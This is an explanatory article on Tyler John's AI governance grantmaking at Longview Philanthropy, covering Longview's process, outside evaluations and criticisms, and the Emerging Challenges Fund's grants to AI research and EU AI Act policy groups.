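# Tyler John's AI grantmaking at Longview Philanthropy

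## Who Tyler John is and what his job at Longview was

Tyler John is a political philosopher who led grantmaking on AI governance at Longview Philanthropy, a nonprofit that helps wealthy people decide where to give. AI governance covers the laws, institutions and company practices that shape how people build and use AI. John joined Longview in 2021 or earlier and left between April 2024 and early 2025. Grantmaking at Longview differs from grantmaking at an ordinary foundation because much of the money belongs to donors who can turn a proposal down.

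### How Longview moves money

Natalie Cargill founded Longview in 2018, according to Longview Philanthropy's *About* page. It advises major donors for free, and its backers pay for its staff. EA Forum's *Longview Philanthropy*, a wiki entry on the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers), lists several backers, including Justin Rockefeller and Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Longview earns no fee when a donor says yes, which removes one obvious bias, but it still isn't neutral. Its backers fund it because they share its view of which problems matter, and Open Philanthropy was already the dominant funder in the field where John worked.

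Money can reach a grantee through Longview in more than one way, and the difference matters for judging anyone who worked there. With a grant recommendation, Longview's staff write a short case for giving to a particular project, and the donor decides whether to fund it. If the donor declines, none of that donor's money goes to the project.

Donors to a fund leave that choice to Longview, which pools their money and selects the grants. Anyone can give to its public funds. The one relevant here is the Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF), which launched in August 2022 to address risks from AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. Longview set it up with Giving What We Can, an organisation that asks people to pledge a tenth of their income to charity. Private funds are for major donors, who get fuller reports and confidential information. One of these, the Frontier AI Fund, opened in the last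 quarter of 2024 and had raised $8.6 million by the time Longview described it in a 2025 post to prospective donors. It is unclear whether John was still at Longview when the fund opened, or had any part in it.

The options open to donors depended on how much they gave. In the same post, Longview offered its recommendations and the private fund to people giving more than $100,000 a year to AI safety projects, and its full advisory service only to those giving more than $1 million a year. Everyone else could give to the ECF. As a result, the public can see the grants that small donors helped fund, but much less of what large donors funded. Longview reported a total of over $50 million for 2025, across more than 50 projects in all its subject areas, including nuclear weapons. Most or all of that year came after John's time there, so the figure shouldn't be used to estimate the grantmaking during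 his time.

### From Rutgers to Longview

Before he worked on AI, John held a fellowship in bioethics at the US National Institutes of Health and then began a doctorate in philosophy at Rutgers University in New Jersey. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists fourteen works under his name, none of them mainly about AI. In one, he and two co-authors looked for a way to ration health care without valuing the lives of disabled people less. In another, he and Joseph Millum argued that being first in a queue does not in itself give someone a right to be served first. He also joined other philosophers in asking New York courts to recognise chimpanzees, and an elephant named Happy, as persons.

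Longtermism, the view that it is especially important to act now for the sake of future generations, led John towards Longview. The Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research made him a fellow and funded his research on how governments could take those generations into account. He then edited *The Long View*, an essay collection for donors and policymakers, with Longview's founder. In their introduction, Cargill and John (2021) wrote that philanthropy need not confine itself to "mere alms-giving", and that today's philanthropists have both the power and the duty to protect posterity. The book's list of contributors describes John as both Head of Research at Longview and a PhD candidate at Rutgers.

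Two chapters of the book are relevant to his later job. Amanda Askell, then a research scientist at the AI company Anthropic, wrote the one on AI safety, which calls for funding safe development and work on the collective action problems that could undermine it. The other is Sam Hilton's account of a cross-party group for future generations in the British Parliament. As Cargill and John summarise it, one year of a single full-time post was enough for the group to support a bill in the House of Lords, launch an inquiry, press successfully for a select committee on risk and sign up 75 parliamentarians. This is the standard argument for funding policy work, that salaries are cheap compared with the decisions they might affect. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Hilton was a coordinator of the group he was praising, and supporting a bill or signing up members does not mean that the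 government acted differently.

### What he had argued about institutions

Most of John's writing on politics is about how to stop governments from neglecting the long run. In *Institutions for future generations*, an EA Forum post, John (2019) listed 33 possible reforms and tried to rate them for effectiveness, political feasibility, symbolic value and the risk that short-term interests would capture them. By March 2020, when he gave an online talk, *Representing future generations*, the list had grown to about 40 reforms, and he told the audience that not many of them were very good.

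The fullest statement is an essay with William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who helped to start effective altruism. John and MacAskill (2020), in *Longtermist institutional reform*, sort the causes of short-termism into three kinds. Officials may not know enough about the future, in which case it is rational for them to discount it. They may know and not care, because their friends, families and voters are all alive today. Or they may know and care and still be unable to act, because elections reward quick and visible benefits and the next government can undo whatever this one promises. Their reforms each go after some of these causes:

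- Research institutes inside government would supply the missing knowledge. The model is the US Office of Technology Assessment, which produced 750 studies between 1972 and 1995, when Congress abolished it.
- Posterity impact assessments would make legislators publish the long-run effects of a bill, much as builders have to report effects on the environment.
- Futures assemblies would bring together 50 to 250 citizens, chosen by lot and serving for about two years, to advise the government on behalf of people not yet born.

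All three are deliberately weak, because John and MacAskill concluded that bodies with a veto or similar powers are at present too partisan to survive a change of government. Hungary and Israel had each appointed a commissioner for future generations and then lost the post within about five years. For later decades, John and MacAskill sketched a stronger institution, an upper house of parliament whose only job would be to protect the welfare of future people. Its members' pensions would depend on how well their decisions had turned out several decades later, which the house sitting at that time could judge. That house would have a reason to judge fairly, because its own successors would judge it in turn.

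John kept working on this device, which he calls retrospective accountability. It is the focus of a later paper, *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability*, in which the people rewarded are members of a futures assembly. Members have to trust that an institution will still exist decades later and will pay what it owes, yet John and MacAskill themselves list distrust of such promises among the causes of short-termism. In his 2020 talk, John relayed a different worry, that public servants want a secure income in old age and may not welcome a pension that depends on results. He thought the idea needed much more research.

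He was also willing to give up an attractive idea when the evidence went against it. In a 2023 chapter, *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?*, he rejected the idea that giving young people more political power would make governments plan further ahead because the young will live longer. Researchers had found no relationship between age and support for long-term policies. His 2022 dissertation, *Chronopolitanism*, argued that his fellow longtermists had focused too narrowly on human extinction and total welfare, and that states may also owe future citizens political legitimacy.

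Very little of this is about AI. The method could carry over to grantmaking. It was to draw up a long list, score each item against stated criteria and prefer modest measures that would last. Whether John chose grants that way is a guess.

### The job and its dates

John's start date at Longview has to be inferred. His papers and talks from 2020 list only Rutgers and Forethought as his affiliations, and by 2021 he was Longview's Head of Research. Longview's biography of him has the order slightly wrong, or at least compressed, because it puts the completion of his dissertation before he joined, and the dissertation is dated 2022.

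By April 2024, Longview Philanthropy's staff page, *Dr Tyler John*, listed him under a new title, Emerging Technology Governance Programme Officer, and described him as in charge of grantmaking for "the effective governance of emerging technologies, especially artificial intelligence". AI had become his main responsibility, though he had not published on it. According to the EA Forum entry, one of Longview's three core areas until at least July 2022 was longtermist institutional reform, which was almost exactly John's academic specialty. By January 2025 that area had been dropped, and the core areas were AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons.

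John had left by the time Longview wrote its 2025 post to donors, which lists two people on the AI grantmaking team, Aidan O'Gara and Zach Freitas-Groff. The post mentions an event in February 2025, so Longview wrote it in that month or later. John therefore left sometime between April 2024 and the first part of 2025. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Aidan O’Gara* page, O'Gara went on to lead its grantmaking on US AI policy, so he took over at least part of John's area. By November 2026 the AI program had ten staff under a new director, Michael Aird, and was far larger than when John worked there.

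After John left Longview, his independent work received a grant from Manifund, a charity that lets selected individuals direct grants from budgets it gives them. In the approval note, Manifund cited his record at Longview as a reason to fund "some experimentation for him", said that nonprofit pay is too low for even successful employees to take risks with their careers, and welcomed the prospect of a large biosecurity prize. It also agreed to keep some of his plans private. The note is a good reference from someone in the same small field, but it doesn't mention any grant he made, so it is weak evidence about the grants. John now manages an AI fund at the Effective Institutions Project.

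### What can be credited to him

The staff page shows that John led the governance side of Longview's AI work in April 2024. There are several reasons not to attribute every AI grant Longview made in those years to him.

Some of John's colleagues did overlapping work. The Org's *Kit Harris*, a profile on a site that publishes company staff charts, lists Harris as a Longview programme officer from December 2018, with duties that include donor education, research and grant recommendations. According to The Org's *Aidan O'Gara*, O'Gara joined in May 2024 as programme officer for technical AI safety, which is research on making AI systems behave as intended and testing whether they do. John's title covered only governance, and it is unclear who handled the technical grants before May 2024.

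Longview Philanthropy describes the ECF's grants as recommended by Longview "with input from the Giving What We Can research team" and names no individual manager. John does not appear to be listed as the ECF's manager anywhere. By contrast, Effective Institutions Project's *The Foundation Layer Fund* page names him as the manager of that fund, which is his present job. Longview also explains ECF grants publicly in the organisation's name, not an individual's. An AI governance grant from before John left is therefore good evidence about the program he led but weak evidence about his personal judgment. Grants that donors made on Longview's recommendation are even weaker evidence of his judgment, because the donor made the final decision.

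John also said little in public about particular grants, and he seems not to have defended any in a talk or interview during his Longview years. He did comment on the EA Forum under the name tylermjohn. He wrote one comment as a "Programme Officer at a longtermist organisation", noting that the views were his own. After running several hiring rounds, he had concluded that most applicants for jobs in effective altruism were not qualified for them, and that the movement had more junior people than its managers could train. He advised applicants to stop applying and get so good at something that these organisations would come looking for them, though he admitted this was probably too strong. The comment is at least first-hand evidence that hiring was part of his work.

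In another comment, John disagreed with people in effective altruism who had argued that those who give up well-paid careers to work on its causes in effect own part of its funds. He wrote that no such bargain had ever been made, and that the usual moral argument for democracy starts from the fact that states coerce their members, which a charitable fund does not do. He was open to agreements that gave such workers a say, and even to acting as if an agreement existed when nobody had made one, if that encouraged people to do useful work. His answer draws on political philosophy and is convenient for someone whose employer serves rich donors, though the distinction between a state and a fund is real.

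He also considered donors who are not rich. He commented that a giving platform for them would need projects that could absorb at least $10 million a year, run reliably without outside pressure and show in numbers how an extra dollar reduces the risk of human extinction. He guessed that some biosecurity projects would qualify. His one suggestion for AI safety was a crowdfunded computer cluster for researchers, and he expected even that to be hard to model.

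## How Longview advised donors and investigated grants

Longview handles nearly all the work of giving for donors who give more than $1 million a year. Its staff teach donors about AI or Longview's other subjects, often starting with the basics. They introduce donors to experts and other philanthropists, and help them plan their giving. Then they recommend grants, vet the organisations that would receive the money, help with logistics and assess the results.

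Longview does some of its teaching at dinners and retreats. According to its *Community* page, Longview and the Astralis Foundation hosted 25 Nordic philanthropists in Stockholm for two and a half days in September 2024, together with technical experts and leaders from nonprofits and governments. The guests watched demonstrations of deepfakes and bioweapon design that only heads of state had seen before. Such demonstrations can convince donors that a danger is real, but donors still depend on the grantmakers when choosing between organisations.

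It is unclear how much of this work John did himself. The Stockholm retreat took place either in his last months at Longview or just after he left. His colleague Kit Harris's duties included donor education, so John probably did some too.

### From a longlist to a payment

Longview Philanthropy's *Our Grantmaking Principles* describes a grantmaking process that starts with choosing fields. Longview looks for problems that would matter enormously if solved, that allow quick progress, and that few others are working on. It then looks for the parts of each field where more money would help most. It gives the example of seeking out projects on faster vaccine production before COVID-19. The 2026 version, *Grantmaking*, is almost identical, so the written process was probably much the same while John was there.

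Within a field, research staff and a network of outside experts suggest projects for a longlist, and Longview investigates the most promising in two stages. In the first, staff ask what the grant's biggest effects would be and which premises the case for it depends on. They also consider how good the key people are, how similar work has gone before, why the grant might fail, what harm it could do, and what would happen if Longview did not recommend it. In the second stage, they resolve the remaining questions, fix the budget and write down concrete predictions. The project goes to donors only if at least two staff members think it is exceptional, though Longview does not define that term.

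The donor then receives a written report that sets out the theory of change (the steps by which the grant should lead to its intended result), the evidence, the best case against the grant, and Longview's reasons for recommending it anyway. It also includes predictions with probabilities and a plan for following the grantee's progress.

If the donor approves, Longview reviews the organisation's governance, confirms its legal registration and asks about any big changes ahead. The money can come from the donor's own foundation, from a donor-advised fund (an account at a charity that pays out grants on the donor's advice) or from a fund that Longview runs. Longview's staff then check in regularly with the grantee, asking whether the grant has made the world better, how it compares with what they expected and whether they would make it again. Longview investigates afresh before renewing a grant.

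All of this is Longview's description of itself, and the order of the steps is less informative than how consistently the staff follow them.

### What an outside evaluation found in 2023

The best outside evidence from John's time is Giving What We Can's evaluation of whether to recommend the ECF to its donors. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report*, examined Longview's grantmaking in general as well as the ECF's, because he expected some donations to the fund to free up Longview's other money. He did not assess Longview's advice to wealthy donors. He also judged Longview's work on AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons together, so his findings cover John's program only as part of that combined work.

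Longview shared a good deal of private material with Townsend. He read almost the full internal case for several ECF grants and, for the rest, what Longview had told donors. He also saw some or all of the reasoning behind six past grants or investigations from outside the fund, along with grantee questionnaires, the internal guide to the process and an annotated list of advisers.

The evaluation was quick, though, and far from independent. Giving What We Can spent an average of about 10 researcher-days on each organisation it evaluated, and planning and correspondence took up much of that. It had also started the ECF, chosen Longview to run it, and written the fund's public reports until partway through the evaluation. The two organisations belonged to the same legal entity. Townsend disclosed all of this, and also that neither researcher had deep expertise across the subjects Longview funds.

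A more important limit for judging Longview's choices is that Townsend saw only one project that Longview had considered thoroughly and then not funded. He could therefore hardly check whether it had turned down good projects.

Townsend described two grants in detail without naming them. The first was an ECF grant in a technical area, which another funder had referred to Longview for confidential reasons that he thought were good. Longview's staff consulted two independent advisers, who were among the best qualified people he could think of, and talked to the previous funder, which also had technical expertise. They checked references for the people involved, worked out what would happen without the money, and made later funding depend on how the first year went. Townsend looked for missing considerations and bad inferences but found none. He added that he had no direct experience of the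 area and had to take most of the key premises on trust from Longview and its advisers.

The second grant is the more useful test, because it was several years old and Townsend knew the grantee. Longview had discussed possible conflicts of interest, examined the grantee's own evaluation of its impact in some depth, and considered why it might fail to repeat its past success. Several funders wanted to support this grantee, which can lead each to hold back in the hope that another will pay. Longview calculated how much to recommend in a way that was meant to avoid this, but it blacked out the details. Its account of the people involved contained no negative points, which Townsend took as a sign of some lopsidedness.

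Longview had also made forecasts for the second grant but did not fully score them in its two follow-up documents. Townsend checked them against public information and found that the grantee had done as well as they implied, or better. That is encouraging, but it is evidence from only one grant, and the forecasts may have been cautious.

His overall impression was very positive. He was surprised by how large Longview's network was and how actively the staff used it. They had given some projects their first money, helped decide what others would take on, and in one case been closely involved in funding the creation of a new organisation. Outside advisers argued for and against particular grants. For the grants he saw, he could follow the theory of change, and Longview explained why the arguments for a grant outweighed those against it.

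Townsend's main criticism was that the investigations were uneven. Some were much thinner than others, and at least one included very little on how large the grant should be. He could not tell how much of the variation came from Longview sharing more of its reasoning for some grants than for others. Larger grants tended to get more investigation, which is a sensible use of staff time.

Longview Philanthropy's practice fell furthest short of its description in forecasting. It presents quantitative predictions as a regular part of its recommendations, but Townsend found that they were optional. Longview also told him that it now checked them only when renewing a grant. This seems to me the most serious fault on his list, because grants that go badly are less likely to be renewed, and a grantmaker most needs to revisit the forecasts for those grants.

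He also noticed that Longview had no common metric for how much good a grant would do and no fixed bar that a grant had to clear, though several other evaluators had both. Longview instead ranked its options roughly and informally and funded from the top, while also considering whether to save the money or pass the opportunity to another funder. Longview replied that a metric and a bar would take a lot of work to build and maintain, and that it made few enough grants to compare them directly. This persuaded Townsend. Longview also said it would reconsider if it began making too many grants to compare this way. It may have reached that point in 2025, with more than 50 projects, but it is unclear whether it has changed its method.

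Small donors saw less of the reasoning behind ECF grants than Longview's staff did. Townsend found some discussion of possible downsides in almost every case where he could read the internal reasoning, but the public reports left it out. He blamed his own organisation for much of this because it had written the reports.

### Displacement and the Long-Term Future Fund

The ECF told donors that other funders would have paid for many of its projects if it had not. Townsend built the evaluation around this displacement.

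Suppose the ECF gives $200,000 to a project that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have supported. The project gets no extra money, but Open Philanthropy now has $200,000 to spend on something else, which the donor has in effect funded. Whether this is a good result depends on the other funder's next-best grant. It can even be an improvement, for instance if Longview is better placed to support the grantee afterwards. But a donor to the ECF is partly relying on the judgment of Open Philanthropy and of the philanthropists whom Longview advises.

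The arrangement works well only if the funders talk to each other. Townsend found plenty of indirect evidence that they did, including references to a case where Longview and another funder agreed to fund the same project and settled the amounts together. He was confident that Longview coordinated thoughtfully, but warned that he had not checked any detailed example.

He compared the ECF with EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund, a public fund also meant to reduce catastrophic risks.

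| | Emerging Challenges Fund | Long-Term Future Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Typical grantee | Larger organisations, for projects, staff or other costs | Individuals and newer or smaller projects |
| Share of grants on AI risk | Lower | Higher |
| Number and size of grants | Fewer and larger | Many more, and smaller |
| Time spent on each grant | More | Less |
| Would others have funded the project? | More often | Less often |
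| Room to improve the process | Less | More |

Townsend found no justifiable reason to prefer either the ECF or the Long-Term Future Fund for a donor's next dollar, and Giving What We Can planned to split the money in its own fund evenly between them. He did not find that the two were equally good, because he had not managed to compare their cost-effectiveness. He also said that the ECF's better process did not imply better grants. He had once suspected that some of the Long-Term Future Fund's small grants were more cost-effective, but he dropped that view after studying both funds.

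### The complaint about scoring

In 2025, after John had left Longview, Jason Green-Lowe argued that the five largest institutional funders of AI safety, including Longview, choose grants informally and apply no written scoring criteria to most applications for AI governance work. Green-Lowe had run the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that sought funding from all five and closed for lack of money.

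Green-Lowe bases his proposal on the public funding of homelessness services, where he spent five years running grant competitions for about 30 counties. A housing program there could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. A panel of judges scored anything that couldn't be counted. Green-Lowe would let grantmakers overrule the total if they wrote down why. He thinks scoring makes them decide in advance what they value, so they can't simply fund the people and the kind of work they like. Applicants also learn what the funder wants.

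Green-Lowe printed Longview's refusal email as evidence about the organization. In it, Longview praised the group's work and said it knew of more promising projects in AI policy than its donors could fund, but it gave no criterion for the decision and named no weakness. Green-Lowe acknowledged that Longview publishes the questions it asks about a grant, but noted that it does not explain how it weighs the answers. He removed the sender's name and gave no date for the email, so nothing connects the refusal to John.

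The 2023 evaluation supports him on the narrow point, since Townsend also found no metric and no bar. It does not support the broader suggestion that funders like Longview just trust their instincts. Longview had a standard template for investigations, used outside advisers and, in almost all the ECF cases Townsend could check, discussed the possible downsides. But it had no rule for turning its findings into a decision.

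It is less clear whether such a rule would help. One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that groups would do whatever earned points, such as booking pointless meetings with congressional staff. Green-Lowe answered that a funder can also score the quality of the meetings. That is fair, but judging quality brings back the personal judgment that the points were supposed to limit. The Long-Term Future Fund already scores applications from −5 to +5, which Green-Lowe dismissed as turning a subjective opinion into a number. His homelessness example also relies on outcomes that someone can count within a year or so, while he concedes that funders of AI governance get very little feedback about what worked. A rubric would make their decisions more consistent, but it could also lead them to repeat the same mistakes.

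His argument about applicants is stronger. A group that isn't told why it was refused can't improve its next proposal or work out that it should stop applying. Townsend's evaluation can't be used to defend Longview on this, because he relied on documents and Longview's answers to his questions, and only one of the cases he saw was a refusal.

Green-Lowe also complained that AI safety grantmakers had almost no experience of ordinary philanthropy. He suggested that Longview's AI staff learn from Carl Robichaud, their colleague on nuclear weapons, who had spent a decade making grants at the Carnegie Corporation. The complaint would have applied to John, whose background was in academic philosophy.

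### The complaint about trust

Oliver Habryka, who works on the discussion site LessWrong, made a different criticism in a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen of Manifund. A rich person who wants to give money away has to let someone else choose where it goes, and cannot easily tell whether that person is serving the donor's aims or their own. GiveWell, which recommends charities, addressed this by publishing its reasoning for anyone to check. In Habryka's view, Longview never tried to do the same and relies on building such strong relationships with its donors that they stop worrying.

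Habryka thinks the need to keep a donor's confidence distorts the grants, because it leads advisers to propose projects that sound good after a moment's thought. He believes that most of the possible impact is lost that way. Very few of Longview's grants had excited him. He also suspected that people in effective altruism praise Longview more warmly than they should because they fear the money would otherwise never reach charity. Even so, he expected Longview's advice to be better than most advice a rich donor could get.

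Habryka was planning a rival platform on which several recommenders would each rank the applicants in the order they would fund them. The donor would see exactly which grants another million dollars would fund before committing anything. Chen, who mostly agreed with him about Longview, also helps run a competing way of giving. He warned that the AI-made transcript of their conversation sometimes distorts what the speakers meant, so Habryka's exact words shouldn't carry much weight.

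A commenter who knew some of Longview's AI grantmakers disagreed, writing that they cared far more about finding good projects than about managing donors, and would share their best opportunities with a donor who asked for them. The commenter said the pressure to choose grants that are easy to explain applied to the ECF, which was tiny. But the commenter acknowledged that Longview might give weaker recommendations to donors who did not accept the stranger arguments about AI, and that its grants are hard to debate because it does not publish most of them. Someone else replied that this lack of publication was the whole problem, and asked what stopped Longview from publishing a list of its grants.

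Habryka is too pessimistic about Longview's written reasoning. Longview's large donors receive a report on each recommended grant, and the cases for grants that Townsend read in 2023 contained arguments that a careful reader could follow and dispute. Donors can check the work or pay someone to check it, but the public can't, and an evaluation based on confidential papers only partly makes up for that. Townsend acknowledged this, telling his readers that they "will still have to trust our judgement and reasoning to a significant extent".

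The charge that donors never see some of the best projects is much harder to test, because a project that staff leave out produces no report. As of November 2026, Longview Philanthropy does not let donors direct or approve its grant evaluations or its choice of focus areas. It also refuses donations from frontier AI companies, their founders and their board members. These rules make it harder for a donor to influence an investigation, but an adviser could still guess what a donor will accept and show the donor only that. It is unclear whether Longview had these rules in John's time.

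## What the program set out to fund and what it paid for

In a 2024 post about the ECF, Longview Philanthropy named three ways for donors to reduce the risks from AI: improving governments' capacity, shaping national and international policy, and supporting technical safety work. Longview's older page for donors, *Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, starts with the technical problem of making AI systems reliably pursue their users' goals. It then turns to companies and governments, which would have to coordinate to spread the solution and to stop a malicious or reckless actor from deciding the world's future. To show donors what was at stake, Longview cited a 2022 survey that asked AI researchers to imagine machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. On average, the researchers gave a 14% chance that the effect would be extremely bad, such as human extinction.

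Almost any AI safety project would fit one of these aims, so the grants are a better guide to what Longview valued. The public can see individual AI grants mainly through the ECF.

### The fund's two tests

ECF grants had to meet Longview's usual criteria, and Longview preferred projects that also met two others. The first was legibility, meaning that a wide range of donors should be able to follow the case for the grant and find it convincing. The second was whether the project would benefit from having many donors. For example, a group that advises governments on AI is harder to dismiss as a funder's mouthpiece if it doesn't depend on a single funder.

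Longview did not apply the many-donors test strictly. Under the rules in Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022), the fund's first grants report, a project could qualify by passing either that test or the legibility test. By 2024 Longview preferred projects that passed both. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025), an appeal for donations, says that grantees pass the many-donors test "often, though not always". The legibility test became more demanding after 2022, when the case for a grant only had to make sense to most donors already interested in longtermism.

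Both tests favour established organisations whose work is easy to explain. In the 2025 appeal, Longview told large donors that its private funds could support riskier, more ambitious or confidential projects because reports on those funds are not public. The ECF's grants are therefore probably more conventional than those of the AI program as a whole.

### Research and testing in 2022 and 2023

The fund's first AI grant was $70,000 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research institute at the University of California, Berkeley. CHAI studies how to make AI systems act on human values, including by having them learn those values from people. It also talks to policymakers and companies. Longview, as quoted by Giving What We Can, made the grant because of CHAI's record of training researchers and building up the academic field. The money was for graduate students, affiliated researchers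 and their infrastructure. A grant like this takes years to produce results, and by then they are hard to trace to the money. Longview's 2024 update on past grants covered only those made in 2023, so it gave no result for CHAI.

The largest AI grant of 2023, $220,000, went to ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center that later became the independent organisation METR. Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2023) describes an approach in which someone tests whether a powerful new AI system could do something catastrophic before a company releases it. If it could, the company must give strong guarantees that it won't. ARC Evals worked mainly on the testing, and had already partnered with OpenAI and Anthropic to test GPT-4 and Claude before their release.

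Longview justified the grant as a contribution to AI governance, although most of the money was for the salaries of people doing technical work. Testing could contribute to governance only if somebody acted on the results, and ARC Evals could not make a company hold back a dangerous model. The value of its testing therefore depended on company promises or on laws that others would have to secure. Longview later described the outcome as "Automated AI evaluations". METR has since become one of the best-known independent testers of AI models, but little of the credit belongs to the ECF, because ARC Evals was seeking millions of dollars for the following 18 months and other donors advised by Longview also gave to it.

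Another $110,000 went to Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas at Harvard University for interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system when it produces an answer. Longview relied on other experts' excellent reviews of the pair's earlier work. The money was mainly for a computing cluster and for hiring graduate students or postdoctoral researchers. In its update, Longview reported that they had "Investigated LLMs' beliefs and guardrails" (LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind chatbots). That description gives no findings, so a donor could not tell from it whether the research had made any system safer.

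FAR.AI, a technical safety research group, received $100,000. The grant was not among those announced in August 2023, so it probably came later that year. Longview summarises the result as "Found vulnerabilities in superhuman AI", referring to AI that plays the board game Go. FAR.AI had shown that amateurs could beat Go programs far stronger than any human by playing a particular circular pattern. FAR.AI's *Beyond the Board* then tested three ways of defending the programs. The defences stopped the known attacks, but the researchers found new kinds that got past them.

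The follow-up is the more useful result for AI safety, since it suggests that patching known weaknesses may not be enough even in a game with fixed rules. It is also the only part the grant could plausibly have helped with, because the amateurs' victories were public by early 2023. FAR.AI has grown a great deal since then. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, it said that a range of funders would help it stay independent. Longview's many-donors test rests on the same argument. The ECF's grant was about 0.3% of that funding.

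In the two early grants reports, Longview gave the quality of the people or their plans as its reason for each AI grant. For two biosecurity grants in 2023, it instead cited a gap in other funding. One paid for work that the Nuclear Threat Initiative would otherwise have had no money for. The other went towards the salary of a research director at an epidemiology centre whose usual funders pay only for research. Longview cited no such gap for CHAI, Harvard or ARC Evals. That fits Townsend's 2023 finding that other funders would have paid for many of the ECF's projects anyway.

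### The turn to policy in 2024

None of the ECF's 2024 grants went to technical AI research. The largest sum, $733,000, went to six European civil society organisations working on the Code of Practice for the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. All six had been invited to help draft the code, which sets out how companies that develop general-purpose AI models can comply with the law, including how developers of the most capable models should assess and reduce serious risks. The code therefore addresses how to make companies act on what the tests find, which ARC Evals could not do itself. In its 2024 post, Longview does not name the six groups or say how it divided the money, which averages about $122,000 each.

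The Horizon Institute for Public Service received $150,000 to place people with technical expertise in the US government, which serves Longview's aim of improving governments' capacity. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, also received $150,000 to advise on AI and biosecurity policy.

These grants are the closest to John's job. But drafting of the code didn't begin until late September 2024, so he may have chosen the European grants, or he may have already left.

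The table shows how the ECF divided its money in each of the three years.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and testing | $70,000 | $430,000 | $0 |
| AI policy and government expertise | $0 | $0 | $883,000 |
| AI and biosecurity policy combined | $0 | $0 | $150,000 |
| Everything else | $105,000 | $302,000 | $260,000 |
| Total | $175,000 | $732,000 | $1,293,000 |
| AI share | 40% | 59% | 68% to 80% |

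The range for 2024 depends on how much of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's grant counts as AI work. Even the lower figure may be too high, because it includes the whole Horizon grant, which Longview described as funding technical expertise in general. Without Horizon, the share that certainly went to AI is 57%, slightly less than in 2023. But a $50,000 grant for unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts may also have concerned AI.

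Joint funding makes little difference to these shares. Longview's other donors also gave money to the Harvard and METR projects, but the amounts Longview lists match Giving What We Can's record of the fund's own grants, so they exclude that money. The only jointly funded project in 2024 was the US–China talks. If the $50,000 for those talks includes other donors' money, AI's share of the fund rises by at most three percentage points.

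Longview's fund deliberately spread its first grants across AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons, partly because even expert grantmakers were unsure where the next dollar would do the most good. AI's low share in 2022 is therefore weak evidence of how Longview ranked the risks. The fund expected to keep spreading its grants unless one cause came to offer clearly better opportunities. AI received more than half the money in both 2023 and 2024.

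The kind of AI work funded changed more clearly than AI's share did, but most of that change comes from the European grants, which were a response to one event. In 2025 the fund again supported both policy and research, including groups that test what AI systems can do and whether they could help someone make a biological weapon. Longview may simply have taken a one-time opportunity in 2024.

### How well the European grants fit the fund

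Longview offered the European grants as a model for the ECF. It said the work was important and easy to explain, the groups needed varied funding to remain credibly independent, and the fund could pay them quickly. The case is easy to explain, since companies can afford to send staff to help shape the rules that will apply to them, while a small nonprofit may need a grant to take part.

Speed is harder to judge, because Longview did not say when it approved or paid the grants. The ECF has an advantage because the money is already in the fund, so Longview need not look for a willing donor. But it has not always paid quickly. In August 2023 Giving What We Can apologised for publishing its grants report two months late, partly because of delays in getting the money to grantees.

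The European AI & Society Fund was also willing to pay for this work. Its *Call for Proposals* offered grants for putting the AI Act into practice, and eligible costs included time spent on the code's sub-committees. According to fundsforNGOs, a site that lists funding opportunities, the deadline was 10 November 2024, more than a month after drafting started. The fund then had to choose among 61 applications, as it reported in *New grantees start work to put social justice at the heart*. A group that waited for this money would have missed the start of the process.

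It would also have received less. The European fund gave at most €60,000 per grant, about half of Longview's average, and would not pay for staff to expand an organisation. Its stated purpose was social justice, so a group mainly concerned with catastrophic risks might have had a weak application. Longview was therefore probably filling a real gap, though a smaller one than it suggested when it said that the ECF looks for gaps that other donors "cannot or will not fill". Yet Giving What We Can's donation page, *Emerging Challenges Fund*, warned that major funders often respond to an ECF grant by giving less to the same organisation.

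The argument about independence is the weakest of the three. The money came from many people, most of whom gave modest amounts and had no obvious stake in the rules, but Longview chose the six groups. A group that received $122,000 from the ECF therefore gained one new funder with its own views about AI, not hundreds. If a company accused such a group of speaking for its backers, the group could truthfully say that no rich individual or firm had paid for its work on the code, but not that its funding reflected a wide range of opinion.

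The European Commission published the finished code in July 2025. Hundreds of people and organisations took part in the drafting, so it would be very hard to show that these six changed any particular passage.

### AI grants outside the fund

A few of Longview's other AI projects are public, usually because someone else disclosed them. Open Philanthropy gave Longview €720,000 (about $770,000 at the time) to work with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, on policies that could reduce existential risks from AI. The grant was slightly larger than the ECF's total spending on all six European groups. Longview received this money for a project, rather than choosing where a donor's money should go. The subject was close to John's specialty, but Open Philanthropy's description does not mention him.

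*LONGVIEW PHILANTHROPY USA INC*, a profile on the funder-data site Impala that draws on US tax filings, shows that Longview's American charity made five grants in 2024, totalling $455,100. Horizon received $116,300, which could be part of the ECF's $150,000 or a separate grant. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works on many causes, received $219,000. The profile does not give the purpose of either grant, so neither can safely be counted as AI funding.

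Longview has since become somewhat more open about the AI work it supports outside the ECF. Its *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* invited applications for between $2 million and $10 million. Even the bottom of that range is more than the ECF spent on AI from 2022 to 2024. HEMs are features built into AI hardware that could help enforce export controls, protect a model from theft or check that a country is keeping to an agreement on AI.

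The manager of another private fund, which supports research on whether AI systems could be sentient, said in a public comment that roughly half of its spending went to bringing new people into the field and 40% to research. He named no recipients, which shows that Longview can share useful information about a private portfolio without breaking confidences. No similar breakdown seems to exist for the governance grants made during John's time there.

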